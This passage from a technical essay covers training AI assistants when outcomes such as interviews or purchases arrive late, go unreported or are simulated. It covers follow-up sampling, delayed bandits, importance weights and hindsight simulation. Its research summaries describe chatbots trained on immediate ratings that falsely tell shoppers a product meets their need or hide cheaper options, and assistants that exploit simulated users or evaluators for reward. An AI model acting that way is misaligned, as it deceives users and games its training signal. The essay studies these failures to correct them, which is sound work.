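Across 97 of the shopping runs, those with a higher share of failures among their accepted attempts tended to have lower final scores (a rank correlation of −0.81). This correlation is partly circular, since a collapsed model produces only failures to learn from. The first night gives better evidence. Of 20 runs with a judge that read reactions, seven trained on a failure that night, and six of those ended at 3 or below. Larger models may be less easily harmed by training on failures. The models in these runs had at most 1.7 billion parameters, and most of what they learned in the shop was to complete a purchase.

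Kongsilp suggests learning instead from later actions, such as returns and cancellations, which aren't influenced by politeness. Using them would bring back the problem of delay.

### Silence is different from delay

Correcting for delay can't recover outcomes that users never report, and the users who do report are unlikely to be typical. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, notes that people choose whether to click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and may click mostly when a response was especially good or bad.

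In the earlier example, 200 of the 1,000 job applicants eventually get an interview. If 30% of the successful applicants and 5% of the unsuccessful ones report back, the developer receives 60 reports of success and 40 of failure. The true success rate is 20%, but the developer would estimate 60% by counting only the applicants who report, or 6% by counting silence as failure.

Waiting doesn't help. With the same delays as before, and bad reports arriving at the same pace as good ones, the developer would see:

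| Days since the conversation | Good reports | Bad reports | Success among reporters | Success if silence counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 30 | 20 | 60% | 3% |
| 14 | 45 | 30 | 60% | 4.5% |
| 28 | 56 | 38 | 60% | 5.6% |
| 365 | 60 | 40 | 60% | 6% |

The reports alone can't reveal the true rate. Let p be the success rate, a the share of successful applicants who report, and b the share of unsuccessful ones who do. The developer knows only that:

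p × a = 0.06

(1 − p) × b = 0.04

These are two equations with three unknowns. The true values (p = 20%, a = 30%, b = 5%) fit them, but so do p = 50%, a = 12% and b = 8%. Any success rate from 6% to 96% fits, depending on how many of the 900 silent applicants got an interview, and even a million users would not narrow that range.

### Following up a random sample

The developer can find the missing number by asking some of the silent applicants. Of the 900, 140 got an interview and 760 didn't. A random sample of 90 would contain about 14 successes, and each person in it stands for ten silent applicants:

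estimated successes = 60 + 10 × 14 = 200

This gives the correct rate of 20%, with a margin of error of about six points. A sample of 300 would cut the margin to about three.

The same weights work for training a reward model. The 100 conversations with a voluntary report each get a weight of 1, and the 90 from the sample each get a weight of 10, which gives weighted totals of 200 successes and 800 failures. Unlike the weights for delayed conversions, these come from how the developer drew the sample and don't require a model of who reports.

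HIV clinics in Africa use this method because patients who stop coming may have died. *Comparison of Methods for Correction of Mortality Estimates for Loss to Follow-Up*, which uses data from a Ugandan clinic, explains that treating these patients as ordinary censored cases often underestimates deaths. *Estimated mortality on HIV treatment* reports that 28,111 patients in Zambia had dropped out of contact. Researchers looked for a random sample of 2,892 and found out whether the patient was alive or dead in 75% of cases. This raised the estimated share of patients who died within two years from 1.9% to 7.0%.

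Weighting the data matters as much as tracing the patients. *Sampling-Based Approaches to Improve Estimation of Mortality among Patient Dropouts* reports on a programme in western Kenya where the records showed 1.7% of patients dying within a year. Adding the deaths outreach workers discovered raised this to 2.8%. Weighting to account for the lost patients whom nobody had found raised it to 9.2%.

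Some people don't respond to follow-up either. In Kenya, the workers sought 1,143 people and learned what had happened to only 621. Suppose the developer contacts the 90 silent applicants, and 80% of the successful ones answer but only half of the others do. The developer would then learn of about 11 successes and 38 failures, and the estimated rate for all 1,000 applicants would be 26.5%. This is still much closer to the truth than 60% or 6%. A second, more persistent attempt to reach the people who didn't answer would probably help more than a larger first sample.

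### Following people for a year

The trial of personal advice kept about 95% of its participants for two to three weeks, but some advice takes much longer to turn out to be good or bad. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with AI characters, and tried to survey them again about a year later. Only 439 (37.1%) returned.

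Most of the loss occurred because the researchers could no longer contact participants. They had recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and 59.54% of the original participants were no longer active there. That leaves about 480 people who might still have been reachable, and roughly nine in ten of them took part. An assistant's developer could probably avoid some of this loss by asking users for an email address and permission to use it.

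The people who returned differed from those who didn't. Participants whose well-being was one standard deviation above average at the start had 27% lower odds of returning, and those whose chatbot use was one standard deviation more intensive than average had 37% lower odds. People who had completed many earlier Prolific studies were more likely to return. The researchers estimated each person's chance of returning and adjusted their results for it, but this can't correct for differences they didn't measure. Inviting three times as many people would make up for the lost responses, but the people who answered still wouldn't be representative.

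Participants received $4 for the first survey and $10 for the second, and the total came to about $21 for each person who completed both. That is affordable for a sample of a few hundred, but not for every conversation. The survey also reached people who would not have appeared in the product's own logs, since 108 of the 439 had stopped using Character.AI.

### Privacy and consent

An assistant with access to a user's email could find interview invitations that the user never mentions. That access would also expose far more than the developer needs, including messages from employers who never agreed to take part. Users who allow it may differ from those who refuse, so this approach would need a follow-up sample too.

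Ordinary privacy protections also make late outcomes harder to use. Nie and colleagues remove identifying information before conversations reach annotators or training, which makes it difficult to match a conversation with an interview two months later. According to *Who's in Charge?*, Anthropic keeps rated Claude conversations longer than unrated ones, which it keeps for a limited time, so the researchers had to use rated conversations to study changes over time. The conversations kept long enough to be matched with a late outcome may therefore come from the same self-selected users who distort the ratings.

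The Character.AI researchers invited only people who had agreed to further contact, asked for consent again before the second survey, and collected no identifying information. A developer could ask applicants at the end of a conversation whether it may send them one question two months later. To compare two versions of the assistant, it would need to store only a contact address, the version and the answer. To train a reward model, it would also have to keep the conversation until the answer arrives, and users should know that when they agree.

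## Outcomes that arrive after the model has changed

By the time an applicant answers a follow-up question two months after a conversation, the developer may have updated the assistant many times, so the answer may describe the results of a much older version. Recommendation systems have a milder form of this problem, because they must keep choosing what to show before the results of earlier choices arrive.

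### Choosing while results are pending

In a *bandit problem*, a system repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only the result of the option it picked. Suppose a job-application assistant can open a cover letter in two ways. Opening A leads to interviews for 20% of users and opening B for 15%, but the developer doesn't know this and has to try both. Each use of B costs 0.05 interviews on average. *Regret* is the sum of these losses:

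regret = Σ (average result of the best option − average result of the option chosen)

Delay adds only a limited amount of regret if the averages stay constant, as Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013) proved in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*. Their method keeps a queue of results for each option. An ordinary bandit algorithm, built for immediate results, takes one from the queue each time it picks that option. If the queue is empty, the system keeps using the option with real users until a result arrives. The only extra cost comes from these repeated choices:

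regret with delay ≤ regret without delay + Σ (loss per use of option i × most results of option i pending at once)

With 100 users a day and a two-week wait, at most 1,400 results are pending at any time, so the delay reduces the total number of interviews by at most 0.05 × 1,400 = 70, however long the system runs.

The queues work only if failures are reported too. When an advertiser hears only about purchases, every queue contains only successes and every ad seems to convert 100% of the time. *Stochastic Bandit Models for Delayed Conversions* solves this by counting each past choice as a fraction, equal to the share of conversions that arrive by its age. Suppose 1,000 people got opening A two weeks ago and another 1,000 got it a week ago. If three quarters of interviews are reported within two weeks and half within one, the 2,000 users count as 750 + 500 = 1,250. If 250 have reported an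 interview, the estimated interview rate is 250/1,250, or 20%.

The algorithm then adds a margin for uncertainty and picks the option with the highest plausible rate, so it doesn't abandon an option after a few unlucky results. Here the margin is 1.6 times (2,000/1,250) as wide as it would be if all the results were final.

A simpler policy ignores every choice whose window is still open. No algorithm can learn faster in the long run, but this policy learns nothing until the first window closes. In simulations of 10,000 choices with a window of 1,000, the corrected count had far lower regret early on. However, the corrected count assumes that delays are the same for every option, which would be wrong for two styles of advice that work at different speeds.

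### When the best option keeps changing

If the better opening changes, the developer can lose another 70 interviews after each change. Vernade, György and Mann (2020), in *Non-Stationary Delayed Bandits with Intermediate Observations*, describe the extreme case, where conditions change as often as results arrive. Every result is then out of date by the time it arrives, so the system can't learn anything.

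Their remedy uses an early signal whose meaning stays the same. For example, the popularity of a book may change every week, but someone who downloads it may be equally likely to read it whenever that happens. The expected result of option a today is then:

Σₛ (chance today that option a produces signal s) × (average final result after signal s)

The system estimates the first factor from recent signals and the second from old outcomes. It then has to wait out the delay only once, instead of after every change.

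This relies on the surrogacy assumption behind the surrogate index and on a stable link between the early signal and the result. Esposito, Masoudian and colleagues (2023) proved in *Delayed Bandits* that if the link can change arbitrarily, early signals don't improve the rate of learning. With a stable link, they help if there are fewer kinds of signal than rounds of delay.

### Spotify's impatient bandits

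Spotify wants to recommend podcasts that people keep returning to, which it measures over the 60 days after a user first listens. A new show has no 60-day results. McDonald, Maystre and colleagues (2023), in *Impatient Bandits*, proposed forecasting them from the first days of listening:

1. Take complete 60-day listening records for older shows. Calculate the average pattern, how much shows differ, and how closely early listening tracks later listening. These form the *prior*, the belief about a new show before anyone has heard it.
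2. Recommend the new show to some users and record whether each one listens on each following day.
3. Use the days observed so far to update the forecast for all 60, along with its uncertainty.
4. For each show, draw a random value from the current range of plausible results, and recommend the show with the highest draw. This rule, called *Thompson sampling*, gives uncertain shows a chance and gradually drops the weak ones.

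Here is the update in step 3 with invented numbers and a single early signal. Among past shows, 10% of new listeners return the next day on average, with a standard deviation of 4 points between shows. Listeners are active on 6 of the 60 days on average, with a standard deviation of 3 days, and the correlation between the two measures is 0.8. A new show gets 100 listeners and 18 return the next day. Chance alone would move that percentage by about 3 points, so:

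change in forecast = (0.8 × 4 × 3) / (4² + 3²) × (18 − 10) = 3.1 days

The forecast rises from 6 days to 9.1. If 180 of 1,000 listeners had returned, chance would matter less and the forecast would rise to 10.5.

A longer paper of the same name, by Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025), tested the method on real listening records. In simulations with 200 shows, the method did only slightly worse than an algorithm that received all 60 days of data immediately. An algorithm that used only next-day listening kept making poor choices. The prior was essential, because with an uninformative one the method did about as badly as waiting 60 days.

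Spotify then ran a two-month live test involving hundreds of millions of users, on a shelf of podcasts they hadn't heard before. Both versions ranked shows by the chance that the user would try them, multiplied by the expected days of listening if they did. The control version learned the second factor only from listeners who had started at least 60 days earlier, and gave newer shows a default value. The test version also used incomplete records. Each showing of a recommendation produced:

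| | Recently released shows | All shows |
|---|---|---|
| New listeners | Nearly 30% more | Slightly fewer |
| Active days within 60 days | Over 50% more | 7% more |
| Minutes within 60 days | Over 50% more | Over 10% more |

Both versions showed about the same number of recommendations. The test version ranked shows by their average forecast, without the random draws of step 4, so the test provides strong evidence for the forecasts but no evidence for Thompson sampling.

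An assistant's developer could forecast interviews the same way if it had complete records for earlier advice. But unlike a podcast's past episodes, the assistant changes while the results come in, because the developer keeps updating it.

### A label from 100 versions ago

Cursor's update cycle takes about five hours. If every cycle led to a release, Cursor would release about 100 new versions in three weeks, so an interview reported three weeks after a conversation would be evidence about a model roughly 100 versions old.

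Updating the assistant before an outcome arrives does little harm to a reward model that predicts whether a letter will lead to an interview. The employer doesn't know which version wrote the letter, so the label is still correct for that letter. Each update changes how often the assistant writes each kind of letter, but the link between letters and interviews changes slowly. The developer can learn that link from old outcomes and use it to score what the current model writes. This resembles the remedy of Vernade and colleagues, with the letter as the early signal.

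The old labels are less useful for kinds of letter that the earlier version never wrote. They can also mislead when a response is one step in a longer conversation, because its outcome depends partly on how the old version continued. *Learning to Fold* (2026), on a robot that folds clothes, describes the same difficulty. The chance of success halfway through a fold depends on the skill of the policy that finishes it. The robot's system therefore records its predictions as it works, never recalculates them, and relies more on actual outcomes as the predictions age. It also multiplies each old dataset's share of training by 0.98 per round, so after 100 rounds that share is 13% of its original size.

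A developer might skip the reward model and train the policy directly, making responses that led to interviews more likely. The usual procedure for this needs responses from the current model, because it improves the average reward of what the model writes now. If the old version wrote a boastful letter 60% of the time and the new one does so 10% of the time, the old records contain six times as many boastful letters as the new version would write.

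### How the weights explode

Importance weights can correct this, as they did for provisional labels. Let μ be the old policy, π the current one, x the request, y a response and r its reward. The derivation, which *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies to a training loss, multiplies and divides by μ:

average reward under the current policy = Σ π(y | x) r(x, y)

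= Σ μ(y | x) × [π(y | x) / μ(y | x)] × r(x, y)

= average of w × r under the old policy, where w = π(y | x) / μ(y | x)

This holds if the old policy had some chance of writing every response the current one might write. A model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, and the weight is a product too:

w = Πₜ π(yₜ | x, earlier tokens) / μ(yₜ | x, earlier tokens)

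Small differences in token probability multiply over the length of a text. If each token of a 500-token letter is 1% more likely under the current policy, the letter's weight is 1.01⁵⁰⁰, or about 145. If each is 1% less likely, the weight is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.007. The first letter would count about 22,000 times as much as the second, although the two models barely differ on any single token.

*VESPO* (2026) points out that the variance of the weight grows exponentially with response length. If the ratio varies independently by about 10% either way at each of 500 tokens, the average weight is 1, but the average squared weight is (1 + 0.1²)⁵⁰⁰, which is again 145. A thousand old conversations would then carry about as much information as seven new ones (1,000/145).

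### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is *clipping*, which caps the weights. With a cap of 4, the letter with a weight of 145 counts four times. Training becomes more stable, but the weighted data no longer represent the current policy.

Many systems don't multiply the ratios and instead weight each token by its own ratio, here 1.01. This ignores whether the current policy would have written the preceding text. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that such ratios are biased, and proposes weighting each token by the product of the ratios up to and including that token. In the example, the weight would be 2.7 at token 100 and would still reach 145 at the end of the letter.

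In *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when training reuses old responses. They saved every response a small model wrote during 1,000 steps of training on maths problems, then restarted from the original model and repeated the same updates on the saved responses in the same order. In principle, this should have reproduced the first run exactly. Without token weights, accuracy fell almost to zero by step 100. With clipped token weights, accuracy tracked that of the first run until about step 600 and then dropped sharply.

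They explain this with the *baseline*, the average reward that training subtracts so that below-average responses become less likely. When the current model wrote the responses, the baseline has no effect on average. But once the new run differs slightly from the old one, for instance through rounding errors, the baseline pushes it further away with each step.

The researchers avoided the collapse by training the model to imitate all the saved responses, right or wrong, in their original order. The model's progress closely followed the first run's, because later responses came from a better model. But the saved responses were good only because the first run had received its rewards immediately, so imitation wouldn't teach an assistant anything from a late interview. Imitating old text can even undo progress. When the researchers replayed the responses from newest to oldest, accuracy rose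 from 57% to 70% within 100 updates, then fell back to about 57%.

It is unclear how quickly old responses lose their value. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) reports that every algorithm tested was less accurate with 16 updates per batch of responses than with 4. In *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026), by contrast, a model trained on one fixed set of responses scored 44.2% after 1,259 small updates and 41.9% after 157 larger ones, though occasional fresh responses still helped. The algorithm and how much the model has changed probably matter more than the number of days or versions. Developers who want to weight old responses should save the model's token probabilities when it writes each response. Otherwise, they would have to keep all 100 versions of the model to recalculate those probabilities.

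A reward model trained on late labels removes the need for importance weights, because it can score new responses from the current policy. But the policy is then trained on any errors in those scores, which are likely to be largest for responses unlike the old ones that were labeled.

Keeping a random group of users on an older version, as one would to check a proxy, would also provide outcomes that need no weights. However, those users would miss three weeks of improvements, including fixes for known faults, and the results would still describe a version that most people no longer use.

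For most developers, the reward model seems the best place for late labels, with a small group on an older version as a check.

### One interview after ten conversations

So far, we have assumed that each outcome comes from one response. In practice, someone might consult the assistant ten times in three weeks. With updates every five hours, they would probably talk to ten different versions. If they then get an interview, the developer has to decide which conversations to credit for it.

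Giving all ten conversations the same reward makes useless advice look as good as useful advice. It would be worse to repeat the mistake of last-click attribution and credit the last conversation before the user reports the interview. That conversation is often practice for the interview, so it takes place after the employer has already decided to offer one.

*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) uses a simulated business in which an AI agent buys fruit and vegetables for a wholesaler over 90 days. Each morning starts a new conversation, and the agent remembers earlier days only through its notes and the business records. In some versions of the simulation, restaurants that receive incomplete deliveries order less in later weeks. Three weeks of deliveries that fall 10% short reduce their orders by two thirds. The agent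 can prevent this by paying for emergency supplies.

The researchers ran 16 models a total of 859 times. Only three models earned more on average than a fixed buying rule, which made $6,412. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best with $7,749, while a scripted expert made $10,795.

For nine of the models, the researchers also checked 323 runs in which incomplete deliveries reduced later orders. In 21.4% of them, the agent wrote that its own shortfalls had caused the drop, but it then protected all its customers within three days in only 3.7% of the 323. These figures probably understate the agents' ability, because some had protected most customers early and had less to diagnose. Still, in one run Claude Opus 5.5 blamed outside demand on day 33 and didn't turn on protection until day 71.

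To train a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, the researchers used an advantage that no real business has, the ability to replay a morning:

1. They took a saved run by another model and restored the business exactly as it was on a morning between day 60 and day 85.
2. The smaller model continued from there four times, with the same future demand and supplier problems each time.
3. A continuation scored 1 if its final profit beat that of the saved run and 0 otherwise. Its credit was (score − average score) / average score.

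Because all four shared the same past, any difference in profit came from decisions after the restored morning. In one example, the saved run had lost $3,632:

| Continuation from day 60 | Ordered in the first three days | Final result | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,364 kg | −$2,725 | +1 |
| Second | 956 kg | −$2,883 | +1 |
| Third, which turned off customer protection | 667 kg | −$3,725 | −1 |
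| Fourth, which ran out of cash | 642 kg | −$3,737 | −1 |

Replaying separates the effect of later decisions from that of earlier ones, but it doesn't separate the later decisions from each other. Training gave the same credit to everything the model wrote in the remaining 5 to 30 mornings, with token weights clipped at 4.

In a business that played no part in training, the trained model lost $4,495 on average and the untrained one $5,984. The $1,489 difference has a standard error of $1,133, so it could easily be due to chance. The change in behaviour was clearer. The trained model turned off customer protection 1.0 times per run instead of 5.8, although it identified the effects of empty shelves about as often as before (85.6% against 84.7%). Steadier protection also exposed another weakness, which was that the model kept too little stock and spent heavily on emergency supplies.

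A developer can't repeat an applicant's third conversation with different advice. The closest substitute is to randomly assign each user to one version of the assistant for a whole job search and compare interview rates. With about 6,000 users per group, that could show which version led to more interviews, but not which of the ten conversations caused the increase.

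## Rating advice after a simulated outcome

If an interview comes weeks after a conversation, or the user never reports it, a developer could have a language model make up a plausible outcome on the spot. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, proposed this at Princeton and called it *reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation*. The method works like this:

1. A real or simulated user talks with the assistant and makes a decision, such as which television to buy.
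2. A *world model*, here a language model that predicts consequences, generates what happens next. The television turns out to have the resolution the user wanted, or it doesn't.
3. An evaluator, either a person or another language model, sees this outcome and only then rates the conversation.
4. The developer trains the assistant on these ratings in the usual way.

Every conversation gets a hindsight rating almost immediately, so there is no censoring and no nonresponse. But the rating is reliable only if the simulation accurately predicts the outcome.

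### Why false hopes stop paying

Liang and colleagues define two ways to value a conversation. Both add up the benefits of what the user does afterwards. The *foresight value* uses the user's own beliefs about the world, while the *hindsight value* uses the world model's predictions:

foresight value = E[U(s, z)], with s drawn from the user's beliefs b(s | z)

hindsight value = E[U(s, z)], with s drawn from the world model's predictions P(s)

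Here, s is the state of the world, z is the user's state of mind after the conversation, and U is the total benefit. U depends on z in both cases because people act on what they believe.

Suppose an application takes an evening, and the user values an evening at 2 points and an interview at 10. The user's real chance of an interview is 10%. An honest assistant says so, and the user doesn't apply. A flattering assistant puts the chance at 60%, and the user applies.

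| Basis for the rating | Honest assistant | Flattering assistant |
|---|---|---|
| The user's expectations | 0 | 0.6 × 10 − 2 = +4 |
| A simulation with the correct 10% chance | 0 | 0.1 × 10 − 2 = −1 |
| A simulation with a 15% chance | 0 | 0.15 × 10 − 2 = −0.5 |

Immediate ratings favour the flattering assistant because its exaggeration raises the user's expectations. If the developer keeps the conversation out of the world model's input, the exaggeration can't change the simulated chance. Liang and colleagues therefore argue that the assistant has no incentive to distort the predictions, even when they come from its own model. The last row shows that the simulation doesn't have to be exact.

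But the assistant can still influence the decision. If the simulated chance were 30%, applying would seem to be worth +1, and training would reward any claim that persuaded people to apply, including the false 60%. Independent simulation removes the reward for raising expectations, but not the reward for steering people towards choices the simulator overrates.

Liang and colleagues also prove that simulating further ahead brings the ratings closer to the ideal. If a benefit counts for γ times as much with each step of delay, and the simulation covers N steps, the error in comparing two assistants is at most:

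γᴺ⁺¹ × (largest benefit per step − smallest benefit per step) / (1 − γ)

This bound covers only the part of the future that the simulation leaves out, so it doesn't account for mistakes in the part the simulation includes.

### Simulated customers

The researchers tested the method on chatbots that helped customers choose products, restaurants and online courses. Each customer had a requirement and three options, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot could see all these details, but the customer had to ask about them. The chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, and Llama-3.1-70B served as the customer, the world model and the evaluator. For each task, the researchers collected 10,000 comparisons between pairs of conversations for training and 1,000 for validation.

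Because the options were invented, the researchers could calculate each customer's true utility. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying something that fails the requirement scores −1. A suitable purchase scores the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. In one test, a customer wanted an 8K television. Two sets were listed as 8K, one at $1,438, which would score 1, and one at $1,860, which would score 0.77. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings recommended a $1,010 set with no stated resolution and told the customer it was 8K. The chatbot trained with hindsight recommended the $1,438 set.

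The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B in the shop, with satisfaction rescaled to run from −1 to 1:

| Training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Outcomes simulated by the 70B model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Outcomes simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Training on immediate ratings left customers almost perfectly satisfied, but a utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of them bought something unsuitable and would have done better to buy nothing. Hindsight training raised utility only a little above zero, so it made the chatbot much less harmful but not very useful. Immediate ratings also raised satisfaction and lowered utility for restaurants and courses.

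In these runs, the evaluator learned only whether the chosen item was suitable, which Liang and colleagues call *partial hindsight*. The chatbot could therefore still be rewarded for hiding alternatives. When one customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks, the hindsight-trained chatbot called a $950 model the only one that qualified, although a $770 model also did. *Oracle hindsight* also gives the evaluator the facts about the other options. Simulation has the advantage of being able to supply these facts, because a real outcome never shows what would have happened if the customer had chosen differently.

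### Two hundred human shoppers

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to shop with Llama-3-8B, randomly assigning half to a version trained on immediate ratings and half to one trained with partial hindsight. Participants chose which questions to ask, read replies the chatbot had written in advance, and decided whether to buy. After their first rating, buyers learned whether the item met the requirement. Everyone then gave a second rating, and buyers could keep or return the item.

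| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The immediate ratings were almost identical, so a developer relying on them would have had no reason to prefer either version. The differences in the other rows are large and very unlikely to be due to chance, though the study used only ten shopping scenarios.

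The task took about five minutes, the researchers chose each participant's requirement, and the outcome was a fact from the product list. The study is therefore good evidence that hindsight training makes a chatbot more honest about facts it can look up, but it doesn't test whether a language model can predict how an employer will respond to a letter.

The benefits extended beyond shopping. After training only on the shop, Llama-3-8B took general tests of truthfulness:

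| Test | Before training | Immediate ratings | Simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, spotting false answers | 57% | 50% | 58% |
| HaluEval, spotting false summaries | 58% | 51% | 60% |
| TrustLLM, average of four tasks on false statements | 44% | 43% | 50% |

Hindsight training also did better than training on immediate ratings on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit falsehoods. On HaluEval, hindsight training improved only slightly on the original model, so those results are clearer evidence that immediate ratings do harm than that hindsight helps.

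Both chatbots were small models from 2023 and 2024, far weaker than the assistants of late 2026. A current model would probably misread fewer product lists, but immediate ratings would still reward it for exaggerating.

### Why advertisers seldom simulate sales

Shops report millions of real purchases, so advertisers can wait for late labels or estimate the missing ones from older clicks. A simulated interview, by contrast, is generated from what the world model learned about job markets from its training text.

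Advertisers need accurate probabilities to set bids, but an assistant can learn from comparisons. If a simulator overestimates the chance of success by five percentage points for every letter an assistant drafts, the better letter still gets the higher rating. The same error in a predicted conversion rate would make an advertiser overpay for every click.

Some advertising researchers simulate users. *Beyond Action Imitation* (2026) trained a model to predict what users do and raised its weighted F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 55 to 62 out of 100. Labels taken from these predictions would still contain many errors.

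### When the simulator makes the same mistakes

In the shop, using the chatbot's own model to simulate outcomes lowered utility only from 0.18 to 0.12. That is encouraging, but mistakes shared by the chatbot and the simulator matter more when there is no product list to consult. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes someone who relied on ChatGPT's description of a workplace policy when emailing colleagues about it. A colleague replied that the policy had been repealed. A world model trained on the same outdated text might have simulated grateful colleagues, which would have led to a good rating for the false answer.

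Simulated feedback on cover letters could fail in a similar way. In the experiments in *Labor market signals*, language models improved letters but didn't bring more interviews. If the assistant and the simulated employer both treat polish as a sign of a strong candidate, the simulation will produce interviews that real employers wouldn't offer.

### When simulated users are too obedient

A simulation also has to predict what people do with advice. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small assistant with different simulated users. One simulator was an ordinary language model told to play a user, and another had been trained on messages real people wrote to chatbots.

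Training with the role-playing model raised the assistant's score with that simulator from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. But when 283 people compared assistants on writing tasks, they preferred this one to the untrained original only 50.6% of the time, compared with 58.1% for the assistant trained with the realistic simulator. Using a larger model for the role-playing didn't help. *OdysSim* (2026) likewise found that some of the models most heavily trained as assistants were among the worst at imitating real users.

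Participants in Suh and colleagues' study judged the text immediately, so the gap might be larger when people have to act on advice. Suppose 18% of applicants get an interview without help. A demanding plan raises this to 28% for those who complete it, but only a fifth do. A simple plan raises it to 22% for those who complete it, and four fifths do.

| Plan | Interview rate if everyone completes it | Actual interview rate |
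|---|---|---|
| Demanding | 28% | 20% |
| Simple | 22% | 21.2% |

A simulator whose users always follow advice would train the assistant to recommend the worse plan, even if it predicted employers' decisions perfectly.

### When the assistant can write for the simulator

In the shop example, the outcome depended only on which item the customer bought, so the world model didn't need the conversation as input. A simulated employer has to read the cover letter, which the assistant helped to write. The developer can hide the assistant's claims about the letter, but not the letter itself. The independence argument then fails, because the simulator has become another reward model with errors the assistant can exploit by writing whatever the simulated employer likes.

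*LOGIGEN* (2026) found this problem with simulated users. An assistant trained with a simulator whose replies varied little got higher rewards in training but did worse when tested with other simulators. A more varied simulator reduced the problem. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that simulated users may also agree with the assistant's errors, and that training can exploit this agreement.

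Zeng, Das and colleagues (*Collaborative Theory of Mind*, 2026) trained an assistant to predict a simulated user's reply and revise its draft before sending it. Its predictions became more accurate, and it solved 79.6% of maths problems, compared with 74.1% after ordinary training. The skill was useful because the reward depended mainly on the correct answer. If the reward had been the simulated user's approval, the assistant could have used the same skill to please the simulator.

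*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) reports that a policy shown 441 pairs of plans couldn't reliably predict which plan in each pair its simulator would score higher. This is only weak reassurance, because training reinforces whatever scores well, whether or not the policy could have predicted the score.

### A second layer of assumptions

Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, give conditions under which an experiment on language models can replace one on people. They treat the simulated response as a surrogate for the human response. If surrogacy and comparability hold, which a surrogate index also requires, the developer can use past human data to learn how to convert simulated results into human ones.

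Persson and colleagues, who work at Spotify, tested this on 417 headline experiments from the website Upworthy. Real readers' click rate was 0.116 percentage points lower for headlines phrased as questions. GPT-4o-mini's predictions implied a drop of 0.045 points, or 39% of the real effect. The best conversions raised the estimated drop to between 0.072 and 0.079 points. The researchers say this closes the gap because the remaining difference could be due to chance, but the estimates are still about a third too small.

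Late outcomes add another layer. The simulated response has to stand in for an early human response, and the early response has to stand in for the late outcome. In the email experiment described earlier, an index based on website visits missed a quarter of the gain in purchases. If a simulation captured 39% of an effect on visits and the index then missed a quarter of the rest, the forecast would show only about 29% of the real effect. (The figures come from unrelated experiments, so this is only an illustration.)

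Hindsight simulation can skip the middle step by generating the late outcome directly. But the developer would then need real interviews to learn how simulated interviews relate to real ones, and it has few of them. Like any proxy, the learned relationship may also fail for new styles of advice.

### Checking simulated outcomes against real ones

Later work has mostly tried to make simulations longer or more realistic. In *E2Sim*, Gong, Yin and colleagues (2026) simulated 60 days in which people's earlier actions affected their later ones. Their evaluator judged more events meaningful than it did with simpler methods, but meaningful events can still be unlikely. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) trains assistants on simulated users' ratings of each reply, so the feedback is again immediate.

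Hindsight simulation has not become standard practice. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, write that training still relies heavily on judgements made in the moment. Training rarely uses evidence about late effects, partly because those effects are hard to trace to particular model behaviour.

Liang and colleagues compared their simulated customer with people in ten scenarios, with 30 participants in each. The simulated customer preferred the same chatbot as the majority every time, but with only ten scenarios, the true agreement rate could still be about 70%. Individuals are also harder to predict than majorities. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), simulated judges matched particular evaluators only about half the time, compared with a third for guessing.

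*Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) checks a simulator against behaviour over several weeks. The study simulated each of 28 people 100 times, and about 90% of their real step counts fell within the simulator's 95% ranges. This is a useful first test, but the simulator had been fitted to the same people's records. Wide ranges can also contain most real outcomes without showing which advice works better.

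For training, the developer needs to check the simulator's estimate of how much outcomes differ between two kinds of advice. Suppose the simulator predicts that confident cover letters will lead to interviews ten percentage points more often than modest ones, when in reality both succeed 20% of the time. If the developer randomly assigned the two styles and learned the outcomes of about 250 users of each, it would have an 80% chance of detecting the error. The developer should keep these outcomes out of the simulator's training, and could use them to correct the simulator's estimate as PPI++ corrects a surrogate index.

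Gebreegziabher and colleagues collected real hindsight ratings with a browser extension. It prompted eight people to rate their chatbot conversations, then to rate them again when a related email suggested that they might have acted on the advice. In two weeks it collected 71 pairs of ratings, made an average of 44 hours apart. Trust changed in 40 pairs and fell in 32 of them. The sample was tiny and most of the conversations were about homework, but the same method could be used to get a rating from a job applicant when an employer's reply arrives.

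*ReLiveGym* (2026) offers another check by replaying weeks of real events and showing an agent how its earlier commitments turned out. This works for predictions that don't affect the events themselves, but it can't show how an employer would have responded to a different letter.

Persson and colleagues also work out how many people to follow, by minimizing the expected cost:

total cost = people followed × cost per person + all users × loss per user from a wrong decision × chance of a wrong decision

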